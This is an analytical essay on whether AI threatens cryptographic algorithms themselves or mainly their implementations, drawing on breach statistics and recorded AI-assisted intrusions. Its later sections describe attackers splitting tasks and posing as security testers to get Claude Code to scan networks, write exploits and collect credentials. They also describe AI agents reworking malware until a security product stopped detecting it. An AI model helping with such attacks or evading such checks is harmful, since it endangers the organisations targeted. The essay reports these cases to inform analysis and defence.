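# Breaking cryptography versus exploiting implementations in claims about AI cyber capability

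## What it means to break a cipher, and the ways around one

Cryptography is the branch of mathematics and engineering that keeps data private and shows where it came from. It relies on cryptographic algorithms, which are published procedures for encrypting a message, signing it, or agreeing on a secret key with a stranger. Banks, hospitals, governments and nearly every website depend on a small number of these algorithms. An attacker who wants the protected data can try cryptanalysis, which means looking for a way to break the algorithm itself with less work than its designers claimed. The attacker can also get around the algorithm through a bug in a program, a careless setting, a stolen password or a gullible employee.

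Security specialists have held for decades that attackers nearly always go around a cipher rather than break it. Many people extend that view to artificial intelligence, expecting it to help attackers find bugs and fool people but to do little against the ciphers themselves. The question gained practical importance on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" of some cryptography now in use. The companies reported no immediate threat to the public and none to the newest US standards.

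### One protected connection

When a customer logs in to her bank's website, the padlock in her browser means that her device is setting up a secure connection and will encrypt whatever she sends, as the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) explained in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*. The connection uses three kinds of algorithm.

A symmetric cipher encrypts most of the data, using a secret key that both ends share to encrypt and decrypt. The most widely used example is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2001. AES repeats one scrambling step, called a round, 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the length of the key. Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, compares the design of such ciphers to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement. Designers want a mess because it leaves cryptanalysts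 no tidy structure to exploit.

The customer and her bank have never met, so they share no secret key. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Web connections mostly use a related method, key agreement, in which both sides compute the same secret from messages that an eavesdropper can read. All of this needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse, with a trapdoor that makes reversing it easy for whoever holds the private key. Mathematicians know only a handful of such calculations. RSA uses one, elliptic-curve cryptography uses another, and post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, uses several more. Green points out that too few people have studied even the older problems for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

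Digital signatures use the key pair the other way round: the private key produces a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The browser uses one to confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. An attacker who could forge signatures could pose as the bank or pass off a malicious software update as genuine, but that alone would not let them read old messages.

The connection can fail at any of six layers. If the algorithm is weaker than its designers thought, every program that uses it has the same weakness, and careful programming cannot fix it.

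More often the algorithm is sound and the flaw is in the cryptographic library, the shared code that implements it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of flaw. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model first found programming errors in several major libraries, and only later found flaws in algorithms themselves.

The third layer is all the other software. Encryption protects the customer's data in transit, but her browser and the bank's server both have to hold it in readable form, and a malicious program on either machine can read it there. Settings are a fourth layer, since an administrator can leave an obsolete algorithm switched on or a database open to the internet. Credentials are a fifth. The bank's private key is stored in a file, and the customer's password may be on a list stolen from another site. A thief who has them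 can log in as a legitimate user while the cipher works as designed. People are the last layer, since an attacker can talk them into handing over access, as in phishing.

The layer that an attack defeats is its route. An attacker needs only one, so the cost of getting at the data is roughly the cost of the cheapest:

cost of attack = min(algorithm, library, other software, settings, credentials, people)

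A stronger algorithm doesn't help the customer while a phishing email costs pennies, and a cheaper attack on the algorithm changes nothing until it costs less than the other attacks. But comparing costs leaves out what the attacker gains. A stolen password opens one account, while a practical break of a widely used algorithm would open every connection that relies on it, possibly including connections from years ago.

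### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength in bits. An algorithm has *b* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^*b* steps. For a good symmetric cipher, no known attack is much faster than trying every key, so a 128-bit key gives about 128 bits of security. Public-key algorithms have more structure to exploit, so they need much longer keys for the same strength.

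The time an attack takes is the number of steps, 2 raised to the number of bits, divided by the attacker's speed. A million machines each doing a billion steps a second do 10^15 steps a second in total. At that speed, 2^64 steps (about 1.8 × 10^19) take about five hours, while 2^128 steps (about 3.4 × 10^38) take roughly 10^16 years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

| Bits of security | Steps | Time at 10^15 steps a second |
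|---|---|---|
| 56 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 72 seconds |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 5 hours |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | about 38 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^16 years |

The bit scale is exponential, which a lot of reporting gets wrong. An attack that halves the *work* removes one bit, and cutting 10^16 years to 5 × 10^15 makes no practical difference. Halving the *bits* reduces the number of operations to its square root, which cuts 10^16 years to five hours. Reporters could describe either result as "twice as weak". Anthropic published two attacks in July 2026. The one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, roughly halved the bits. The one on a shortened version of AES ran 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, which amounts to only eight to ten bits.

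The number can mislead. It describes the best *known* attack, so a new attack can lower it suddenly, and it never rises on its own. A "step" may be one encryption in one analysis and a different operation in another. The count also leaves out other things an attack may need, such as a huge amount of memory or a victim who will encrypt an enormous number of messages chosen by the attacker.

### What "broken" means

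Suppose a designer claims an algorithm has 128 bits of security, and somebody publishes an attack that takes 2^120 steps. At the speed above, the attack would take about 40 trillion years. Many cryptographers would still call the algorithm broken, because the claim was false.

There are good reasons for this convention. Nobody can prove that a practical cipher is secure, so cryptographers try to beat the designer's number and trust the cipher more as those attempts fail. Attacks also tend to improve as researchers build on earlier ones, and replacing an algorithm worldwide takes years, so it makes sense to warn people while an attack is still useless to criminals. Researchers publish reduced-round attacks, which work on a version of the cipher with fewer rounds than the real one, for the same reasons. Anthropic explains that these techniques might one day extend to the full cipher, and that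 meanwhile they help measure its remaining security margin.

The word "break" covers very different events. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier post-quantum competition, could be completely broken in an hour on a laptop. HAWK lost about half its bits of security, which longer keys could restore, but only by sacrificing the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. The AES attack does not weaken the deployed cipher. A newspaper reader who sees "AI breaks encryption" will imagine a complete break like SIKE's, affecting their bank. Green remarks that most people hear "attack on AES" and panic. Ben-Sasson made a similar complaint about headlines in late November 2026, when Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind cryptography. Those puzzles underlie the new generation of cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, not the generation that most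 connections use today.

A report of a break means little unless the reader knows whether the attack works on the full algorithm, how many steps and how much data it takes, whether anyone has run it, and whether anyone uses the algorithm. Readers can also underestimate a break. "No immediate threat" describes what an attacker can do now, and the algorithm may still have a serious mathematical flaw.

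### Collecting now, decrypting later

An attack that nobody can run yet can already do harm, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once the attack becomes possible. If a break arrives in fifteen years, it will expose a recorded medical record or diplomatic cable that had to stay secret for thirty. Switching to a better algorithm in year fourteen does not protect traffic that was recorded earlier. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a guide from the US agency responsible for signals intelligence and for protecting government secrets, calls this "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" and pairs it with "Trust Now, Forge Later", the corresponding worry about signatures. A device may keep accepting updates signed with an old algorithm long after someone has learned to forge its signatures, and the NSA (2026) warned in a later notice that such algorithms can be hard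 to replace once the hardware is deployed.

That NSA notice, of 2 December 2026, also stated that adversaries already collect encrypted information "to decrypt once the capabilities become available". The sentence does not specify which capabilities, and the notice discusses both quantum computers and recent discoveries by AI companies. In press coverage, Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, wrote that the adversaries were waiting for AI breakthroughs to mature, while CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that they were waiting for quantum computing. It makes no difference to the data's owner which capabilities the NSA meant, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to work out what AI can do to cryptography.

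Harvesting also makes this route hard to detect. Someone who records traffic on a cable and decrypts it a decade later leaves no trace on the victim's machines, while an intruder who uses a stolen password may leave a log entry.

### Bypassed, not penetrated

The view that attackers bypass cryptography owes much to a dispute over British cash machines. In the early 1990s customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", debits they had not made, and the banks replied that their systems could not be at fault. About 2,000 people eventually sued 13 banks for £2 million (Anderson, 2015, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*). Ross Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge, was an expert witness for the customers. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements, searched the literature, and drew on his experience of designing cryptographic equipment for the financial industry.

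Anderson (1993) concluded in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that most of the bank frauds he studied came from implementation errors and management failures rather than cryptanalysis or other technical attacks. The cases were low-tech. One bank, to cut costs, dropped the rule that two people must jointly control unissued cards and PINs, and its losses rose tenfold. Another printed in its branch manual a test sequence that made one model of cash machine pay out ten banknotes, and the thefts began three years later. A small institution issued the same PIN to every customer because of a programming mistake, and nobody noticed for some time because staff handled the PIN letters so securely that no employee saw any but their own. Branch managers who held one part of a secret key gave it to the maintenance engineer because they disliked standing around while he worked.

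A later journal version, also titled *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, reports that two of hundreds of documented failures involved skilled technical attack. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line; in the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications processor so that a cash machine received only approvals. Neither account mentions a broken cipher. The three main causes of phantom withdrawals were program bugs, theft of cards from the post, and theft by bank staff. The banks had prepared for the wrong attackers because they had adopted the defence world's assumptions about attackers along with its cryptography.

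Anderson's evidence is good for cash machines, but it is unclear how far it applies to other systems. The thieves were mostly clerks, technicians and small-time gangs, and the losses came to light because customers read their bank statements. An intelligence agency with cryptanalysts on staff has no reason to rob cash machines, and its victims get no statement that would reveal the attack. Anderson knew this, and complained that governments had hidden their own failures since the Second World War, as if investigators published accident reports only for propeller aircraft and kept every jet crash secret.

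He also wrote that cryptanalysis "cannot be completely ruled out". Some large banks still used home-made algorithms, and others ran RSA with keys of 100 to 400 bits when a safe margin needed at least 500. Some security devices derived keys from a clock, which left about 20 bits of real variety instead of 56, or a million possible keys instead of 72 quadrillion. He cited a Canadian estimate that finding one of the 56-bit keys that protected traffic between banks would take about £30,000 of specialist computer time, which organised crime could easily afford. In one case, two defendants had tried to recruit a mathematics student to break a bank's private algorithm, but the student went to the police.

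Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA, gave this view its slogan in his Turing Award lecture. Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces the slide with his three laws of security, the last of which reads "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated". According to a press account reprinted beneath it, he meant that he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in by heavy-duty cryptanalysis. Another slide predicted that AES would hold for the foreseeable future, but that some public-key schemes and key sizes would fall to attack within a few years. When Shamir returned to his laws at a later security conference, Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’* gave the principle as cryptography "won't be broken, it will be bypassed". This wording drops "typically" and turns an observation about the past into a forecast.

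### Three claims under one slogan

The AI version of the slogan, "AI's real threat is to implementations, not to cryptography," is also ambiguous and can mean any of three things.

It can mean that attackers who use AI currently get in through bugs, passwords and people. Breach investigations and recorded attacks are direct evidence about this, but they cover only the intrusions that somebody detected.

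A claim about AI cyber capability can be a claim about cost, namely that AI lowers the cost of getting around a cipher far more than the cost of breaking it. Industry warnings usually concern cost, but they seldom compare the two routes. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on an open letter in which more than 100 companies argued in August 2026 that AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible. Measuring how much cheaper each route becomes takes separate controlled comparisons, with and without the model. One also cannot assume that cryptanalysis will stay expensive. Anthropic says each of its July results cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, and the person supervising the HAWK work was not an expert in that area of cryptography.

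It can also be a forecast that AI will not come to threaten the algorithms. The old evidence is weakest here. Anderson's banks and Shamir's experience come from a time when skilled cryptanalysts were few and expensive, so a thief would naturally steal the card from the post instead of attacking the cipher. If models can supply the skilled time, one reason for that pattern goes away. In July 2026, Green expected symmetric ciphers to hold up fairly well, because they are deliberately messy and more hours of raw intelligence probably won't untangle them. But he saw "a lot of fertile ground" in public-key cryptography, a little over four months before the December announcement.

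None of these claims implies the others. A laboratory's AI model could find a real flaw in a public-key algorithm even if every intruder last year used a stolen password. Criminals might still never use the flaw, because AI could also have made passwords easier to steal.

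## What breach statistics record

Every year a few organisations pool findings from incident responders, police forces and insurers on how intruders got in. These collections are the best direct evidence that attackers currently bypass encryption instead of breaking it. Together they cover tens of thousands of cases, and none of the entry routes they publish figures for is the breaking of an encryption algorithm.

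The same figures, which people also cite as proof that nobody is breaking ciphers, are much weaker evidence for that claim than the number of cases suggests.

### Three collections of breaches

The largest collection is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 31,000 security incidents from late 2024 to late 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, meaning that data was confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. Almost a hundred contributors supply the cases, and Verizon converts them to a common vocabulary so that it can count them together.

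Verizon's figures for initial access cover 19,905 breaches and exclude those that staff caused through error or misuse. Attackers exploited a vulnerability in 31% of them, up from 20% the year before, and used stolen credentials in 13%, down from 22%. Vulnerabilities were the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 editions. Part of the fall in stolen credentials comes from a change in Verizon's method, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). Verizon now has a separate count for pretexting, a form of social engineering in which the attacker invents a situation to win an employee's trust. Pretexting reached 6% of all breaches, while phishing stayed at 16%. Errors, such as a letter sent to the wrong person or a badly configured server, fell from 12% to 8%.

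Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports on break-ins that its staff investigated. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the announcement of the latest annual report, measures the evidence in hours of investigation (more than 500,000 in 2025), so an outsider cannot easily calculate a margin of error for the percentages. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the report itself, says exploits were the most common entry route for the sixth year running, at 32%. Voice phishing (by telephone) rose to second place at 11%, while email phishing fell from 14% to 6%. Stolen credentials ranked below second, so their share was at most 11%. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that these shares cover only the investigations in which Mandiant could identify an entry route.

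*Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, collected mainly from open sources. Just over half were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website until it stops responding but do not steal data. Unauthorised access made up another 39.5%.

Exploited vulnerabilities account for 60.4% of the unauthorised-access cases in which ENISA (2026) could identify the entry route, about double Verizon's figure. Those cases are only 5.2% of the total, or about 170 out of roughly 3,260, as Hinton (2026) worked out in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact*. Some 103 of the 170 involved a vulnerability, and about 35 (20.7%) involved a misconfiguration or accidental exposure. ENISA's figure of 77.8% for phishing appears to be a share of social engineering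 alone, so it is not comparable with Verizon's 16%.

ENISA's previous edition put phishing at about 60% and vulnerabilities at 21.3%. Hinton points out that those percentages covered all types of intrusion, and that ENISA did not publish the number of cases they were based on. The difference between the editions therefore does not show that vulnerability exploitation nearly tripled.

| Collection | Cases behind the shares | Exploited vulnerabilities | Stolen credentials | Phishing | Error or misconfiguration |
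|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | about 20,000 breaches | 31% (was 20%) | 13% (was 22%) | 16% (was 16%) | 8% (was 12%) |
| Google | Mandiant's own investigations | 32% | 11% at most | 11% by phone; 6% by email (was 14%) | no separate figure |
| ENISA | about 170 intrusions | 60.4% | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | 20.7% |

The table has no column for defeated algorithms because there is nothing to put in it. This is not strictly a count of zero, since the routes named here account for roughly two-thirds of Verizon's breaches and half of Mandiant's investigations, and the rest began in some other way. But an investigator who found that criminals had broken AES or RSA would be very unlikely to record the case only as "other", so it seems fair to treat the number of recognised cases as zero.

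### The list of exploited vulnerabilities

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists flaws that attackers have used in practice in its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV). Each flaw gets one entry, however many victims it had. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2025), a flaw needs an identifier from the CVE programme, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and evidence that somebody has exploited it. KEV therefore doesn't measure how often attackers use phishing or stolen passwords.

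The catalogue held 1,484 entries at the end of 2025. CISA added 245 that year and 185 the year before, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* (2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November 2026, 45% more than its own figure of 224 for 2025. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* showed 1,814 entries in early December.

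Most entries carry a code for the kind of mistake behind the flaw. The IT firm Everywan downloaded the catalogue in late August, when it had 1,685 entries, and found such a code on 1,510 of them. The six most common classes in Everywan's *They are not old bugs* (2026) are:

| Class of mistake | Entries |
|---|---|
| Failing to check input properly | 118 |
| Letting input run operating-system commands | 108 |
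| Writing outside the intended area of memory | 101 |
| Using memory after the program has released it | 93 |
| Other failures to stay within a block of memory | 85 |
| Letting a request reach files outside the intended folder | 78 |

None of these is cryptographic. SecurityBrief US reported that CISA found in a review that 41.5% of known exploited vulnerabilities belonged to classes specialists had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier because developers understand them well and can easily avoid them.

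Nobody appears to have published a count of the cryptographic flaws in KEV, but an analysis by the networking company Aviatrix (2026) gives a rough upper limit. Of the 1,612 entries up to early June, it sorted the 1,236 with a usable class into broad groups. Memory errors made up 30.7%, and injection flaws, in which the attacker slips commands into ordinary input, made up 22%. None of the nine groups it names is called cryptographic, and together they contain 1,171 entries. The other 65, about 5% of those classified, include every other kind of mistake, so the number with a cryptographic label is probably well below 65. It could be higher if some of the 376 unclassified entries are cryptographic, or if Aviatrix counted certificate-checking errors under authentication.

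Even an exact count would not show how many algorithms were broken. The classification scheme has codes for cryptographic weaknesses, including one for software that uses a broken or risky algorithm, but such a code normally means that a developer chose an obsolete algorithm or misused a sound one. A memory error in a cryptographic library is classified as a memory error, not a cryptographic weakness. Neither Everywan nor Aviatrix reports an entry in which attackers defeated an algorithm that specialists still considered sound.

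KEV is also a poor place to look for a cryptographic break. Every entry has a date by which US federal agencies must fix the flaw, which makes sense when a vendor can issue a patch, but no single vendor can patch a weakness in the mathematics.

KEV is much better evidence about what attackers prefer. Aviatrix found that 93.9% of the entries need no special conditions to exploit. Attackers can exploit 41.6% of the entries over a network without special conditions, a password or help from a user. Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities on their systems in 2025, down from 38%, and that a full fix took a median of 43 days. Criminals who can choose among easily exploited and often unpatched flaws have little reason to attempt cryptanalysis.

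### Why the collections disagree

Verizon and Mandiant both put software flaws ahead of phishing. Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's security arm, put phishing ahead in the first quarter of 2026, when it began more than a third of the cases in which Talos responders could determine the entry route. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the team that protects the EU's institutions, traced seven of nine significant incidents to exploited vulnerabilities, though nine incidents are too few to say much about other organisations. These findings can all be right because the four organisations serve different clients.

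Even within one firm's data, the ranking of how attackers get in depends on which breaches are counted. SecurityWeek reported Mandiant's figures for intrusions into cloud services, where voice phishing led with 23%, stolen credentials accounted for 16%, and exploits for only 6%, compared with 32% overall. This is probably because cloud providers do much of the patching themselves, which leaves the customer's login as the easier target. Verizon's shares vary nearly as much. Exploited vulnerabilities began 20% of healthcare breaches and 42% of retail ones, and the share for stolen credentials ranges from 5% to 25% across world regions.

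The categories also overlap. Suppose an employee types her password into a fake login page, and the thief uses it a week later. The attack involved both deceiving a person and using stolen credentials, but it is recorded as phishing if only the first step is counted. Passwork, which has an interest in the point because it sells a password manager, notes that stolen credentials were the first step in 13% of Verizon's breaches but were involved at some stage in 39%. The "exploited vulnerability" category combines flaws in cryptographic libraries with flaws in all other software, so these reports cannot show how often attackers exploit flaws in the code that performs encryption.

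Nobody could explain some of the intrusions, and Hinton suspects that ENISA's 170 explained ones lean towards vulnerabilities. An exploited flaw leaves evidence with a name, a vendor's advisory and a patch, while a password theft can be far harder to reconstruct. ENISA does not say this, but it is plausible. It matters for cryptography because investigators who find password theft hard to reconstruct will find a broken algorithm even harder.

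### From "none recorded" to "none happening"

The collections contain no cases of broken ciphers. How strongly this suggests that ciphers remain unbroken depends on how likely a break was to be recorded there.

Some cryptographic breaks would leave evidence. An attacker who forges a digital signature has to present it to somebody, and investigators may find the forgery later. The spying program Flame, which researchers discovered in 2012, carried a certificate that its makers had forged by attacking MD5, an ageing algorithm that some signatures still relied on. Investigators learned about the forgery because they already had the program.

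Passive decryption leaves no trace on the victim's systems, so the victim never calls Mandiant. The case would not meet Verizon's definition of a breach either, because nobody can confirm the disclosure unless the eavesdropper acts on what he has read or someone on his side reveals it.

Investigators could also see the effects of a cryptographic break and misread them. If an attacker decrypts an administrator's session, reads her password and logs in with it, the log shows a login with a valid password from an unfamiliar address. Most investigators would reasonably conclude that someone had stolen the password by ordinary means and record the case under stolen credentials.

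The collections also contain many attackers who want to be noticed. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's collection, and a ransomware gang has to tell its victim what it has done to get paid. Spies want to stay hidden, and Google Cloud reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases, compared with 14 days across all its investigations. The espionage figure covers only spies who were eventually detected, all of whom had entered a system where they could leave traces.

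A worked example shows how much this matters. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a collection contains 20,000 breaches, none of them through a broken algorithm. Let *r* be the true share of such breaches, and suppose for now that investigators would recognise every one. If the collection is a random sample, the chance that it contains none is

(1 − *r*)^20,000

This chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/20,000, or 0.015%. A larger share would make an empty record unlikely. In general, finding zero cases among *n* puts an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the share at the 95% confidence level, which statisticians call the rule of three.

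If investigators would recognise only one such case in a thousand, the empty record still makes it unlikely that there were more than about three *recognisable* cases. But three recognisable cases would correspond to 3,000 real ones, or 15% of 20,000 recorded breaches. If *d* is the fraction of cases that investigators would recognise, the limit is roughly 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Fraction of cases recognised | Most real cases consistent with none recorded | Compared with 20,000 recorded breaches |
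|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 0.015% |
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150% |

These are upper limits. The breach record could not rule out 3,000 hidden decryptions, but it gives no reason to think they took place. In the last row, hidden cases could outnumber recorded ones, so the record sets no useful limit. A bigger collection would not help much, because doubling it to 40,000 breaches only halves the limit, while nobody knows *d* to within a factor of a thousand. For purely passive decryption, *d* may be close to zero. The real collections are also not random samples, which makes the true limit looser.

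Spies' use of break-ins is some evidence that ciphers are holding, but it is not conclusive. CERT-EU found that espionage and preparation for later attacks were the leading motive in the activity it tracked, and that most of its significant incidents began with an exploited vulnerability. Break-ins cost money and sometimes cause diplomatic trouble, so an agency that could quietly read the traffic would have less reason to attempt them. It might still do so, because a break-in also reaches files that never cross a network and lets the intruder alter or destroy things. The agencies that investigators catch breaking in also may not be the ones that can decrypt.

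Failed public attempts to break a cipher are a better reason for confidence in it than breach statistics. This evidence doesn't depend on victims noticing attacks, though it doesn't rule out a weakness that someone has found and kept secret.

### Past attackers with past tools

Even a complete record of past intrusions would show only what attackers did with the tools they had at the time. Verizon's cases end in late 2025, and the company acknowledged in its press release that they predate "the latest frontier model advancements" (Verizon, 2026). They also predate Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and shortened AES, and its joint announcement with OpenAI.

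In 2025, attackers used AI mostly for things they already knew how to do. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data sought AI help with 15 documented techniques. When attackers used AI to build malware and other tools, the typical technique already had 55 known examples of malware that did the same job, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Google's Mandiant similarly did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

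These shares are useful evidence about 2025, but they can change quickly even among familiar routes. The share for exploited vulnerabilities rose 11 percentage points in a single year of Verizon's data, so a forecast that assumed the next year would resemble the last would have been much too low.

KEV is more up to date. Its 45% growth might be an early effect of AI on bug-finding, but KEV alone can't establish that, because a rise in entries can mean more attacks or better reporting. The date on an entry reflects when CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited a flaw, which can be long after they began. CISA added one Windows flaw from 2008 as recently as May 2026. Everywan calls the catalogue "a floor, not a ceiling", because it leaves out exploitation that nobody has detected yet.

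Future editions of the Verizon and Mandiant reports may be no more informative about ciphers. Even if AI made it practical to break some algorithm, criminals might still prefer bugs and phishing. The reports could then list no broken ciphers for years after an intelligence agency had started breaking that algorithm to read intercepted traffic.

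## Recorded attacks in which AI was used

Breach statistics rarely show whether the intruders used AI, but individual case reports do, and AI companies, security firms and victims have published a fair number since 2025. In the best-documented cases, the attackers got in by exploiting flawed software, using stolen credentials or deceiving people. Nobody has reported that any of these attackers broke a cryptographic algorithm.

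### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against "a handful", according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

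The attackers had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and handed them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for software vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them, which gave the attackers their first access. It then collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other machines to extend that access.

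Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to exploitation, whether to use the stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

That percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. Choosing whom to attack takes a few minutes but determines everything that follows. The group used mostly standard open-source tools and put its own effort into connecting them. Claude's results were unreliable. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

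### Exploits written with AI

A year later, Google's threat researchers described what they consider the first fully automated AI cyberattack, which Russian-speaking hackers ran using a system called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). What appears to be the same system wrote and launched exploits without human input, against flaws that vendors had already patched (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Old flaws are still worth attacking because many organisations are slow to install patches. The hackers gained speed, but tools of this kind leave a lot of evidence behind.

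Google had reported a different sort of case in May. Criminals were planning a mass attack using a vulnerability that nobody else knew about in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The flaw let an attacker who had a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login. It came from the developer's mistaken assumption about whom the program should trust, not from a weakness in any cryptographic algorithm.

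Criminals prepared this attack, but it may never have worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the company's own discovery may have prevented it. The criminals' programming errors probably also hindered it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Google also had no record of anyone asking a model to write the exploit. It inferred from the style of the code that the criminals had used AI, though it did not believe they had used Gemini, its own model. The code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. The company has "high confidence" in its conclusion that AI was used, and the evidence is reasonable. But this method would miss criminals who removed such signs from their code first.

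### Logging in instead of breaking in

Many attackers don't need a new exploit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In some of the most damaging ones, the attackers began by logging in.

Anthropic attributes several of these attacks to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials, though one began with a flaw in a software vendor's website. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code.

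The AI was most useful to the attackers after they had logged in. An operator would give it a general goal, such as copying whatever a stolen credential could reach, and the AI would explore the victim's systems, write the scripts it needed and keep going until it had finished. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Another intrusion went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic thinks the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. People set the goals, tricked employees over the phone and made the extortion demands.

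A Russian espionage group in the same collection targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It relied on phishing, mainly by tricking people into granting access through their email provider's genuine sign-in process. The group obtained mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It used AI to register web addresses, send the phishing emails and watch for victims who fell for them. When a security product began to recognise the group's malware, AI agents modified the malware until the product no longer detected it. The human operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

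The group also used stolen administrator credentials at at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers and diverted guests to pages that delivered malware. Microsoft had published its own report on that method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch, so Anthropic is not the only source for this part of the account.

### The Binance theft

The attackers' use of AI is hardest to establish in the largest theft on the list. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) identified them as North Korean hackers.

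Binance traced the break-in to June, when the hackers used a fake job interview and tampered software to reach engineers' computers. They extended their access through September and October until they reached the systems of the developers of Binance's wallets, the software that holds customers' currency (The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026). In the process, they compromised AI tools that Binance used internally (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). The theft took minutes. Binance then rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026).

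Fake job interviews are a well-known hacking technique, as The Straits Times points out, and staging one does not require AI. Headlines about the theft nevertheless gave the AI tool as much prominence as the fake interview.

The thieves could still have used AI to write messages or code, and Binance might have no way of telling. The theft does show that a company's own AI tools can become part of an intruder's path to its money. But it is poor evidence of how much AI helps attackers, and counting it as a $6.3 billion AI attack is a mistake.

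### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Cathedral, which four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier, announced on 26 October that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours.

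The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. In its draft report, Cathedral said the agents had reached data including salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the suppliers or the flaws.

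Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems that held some business contacts and basic account records. It denied that the agents had reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

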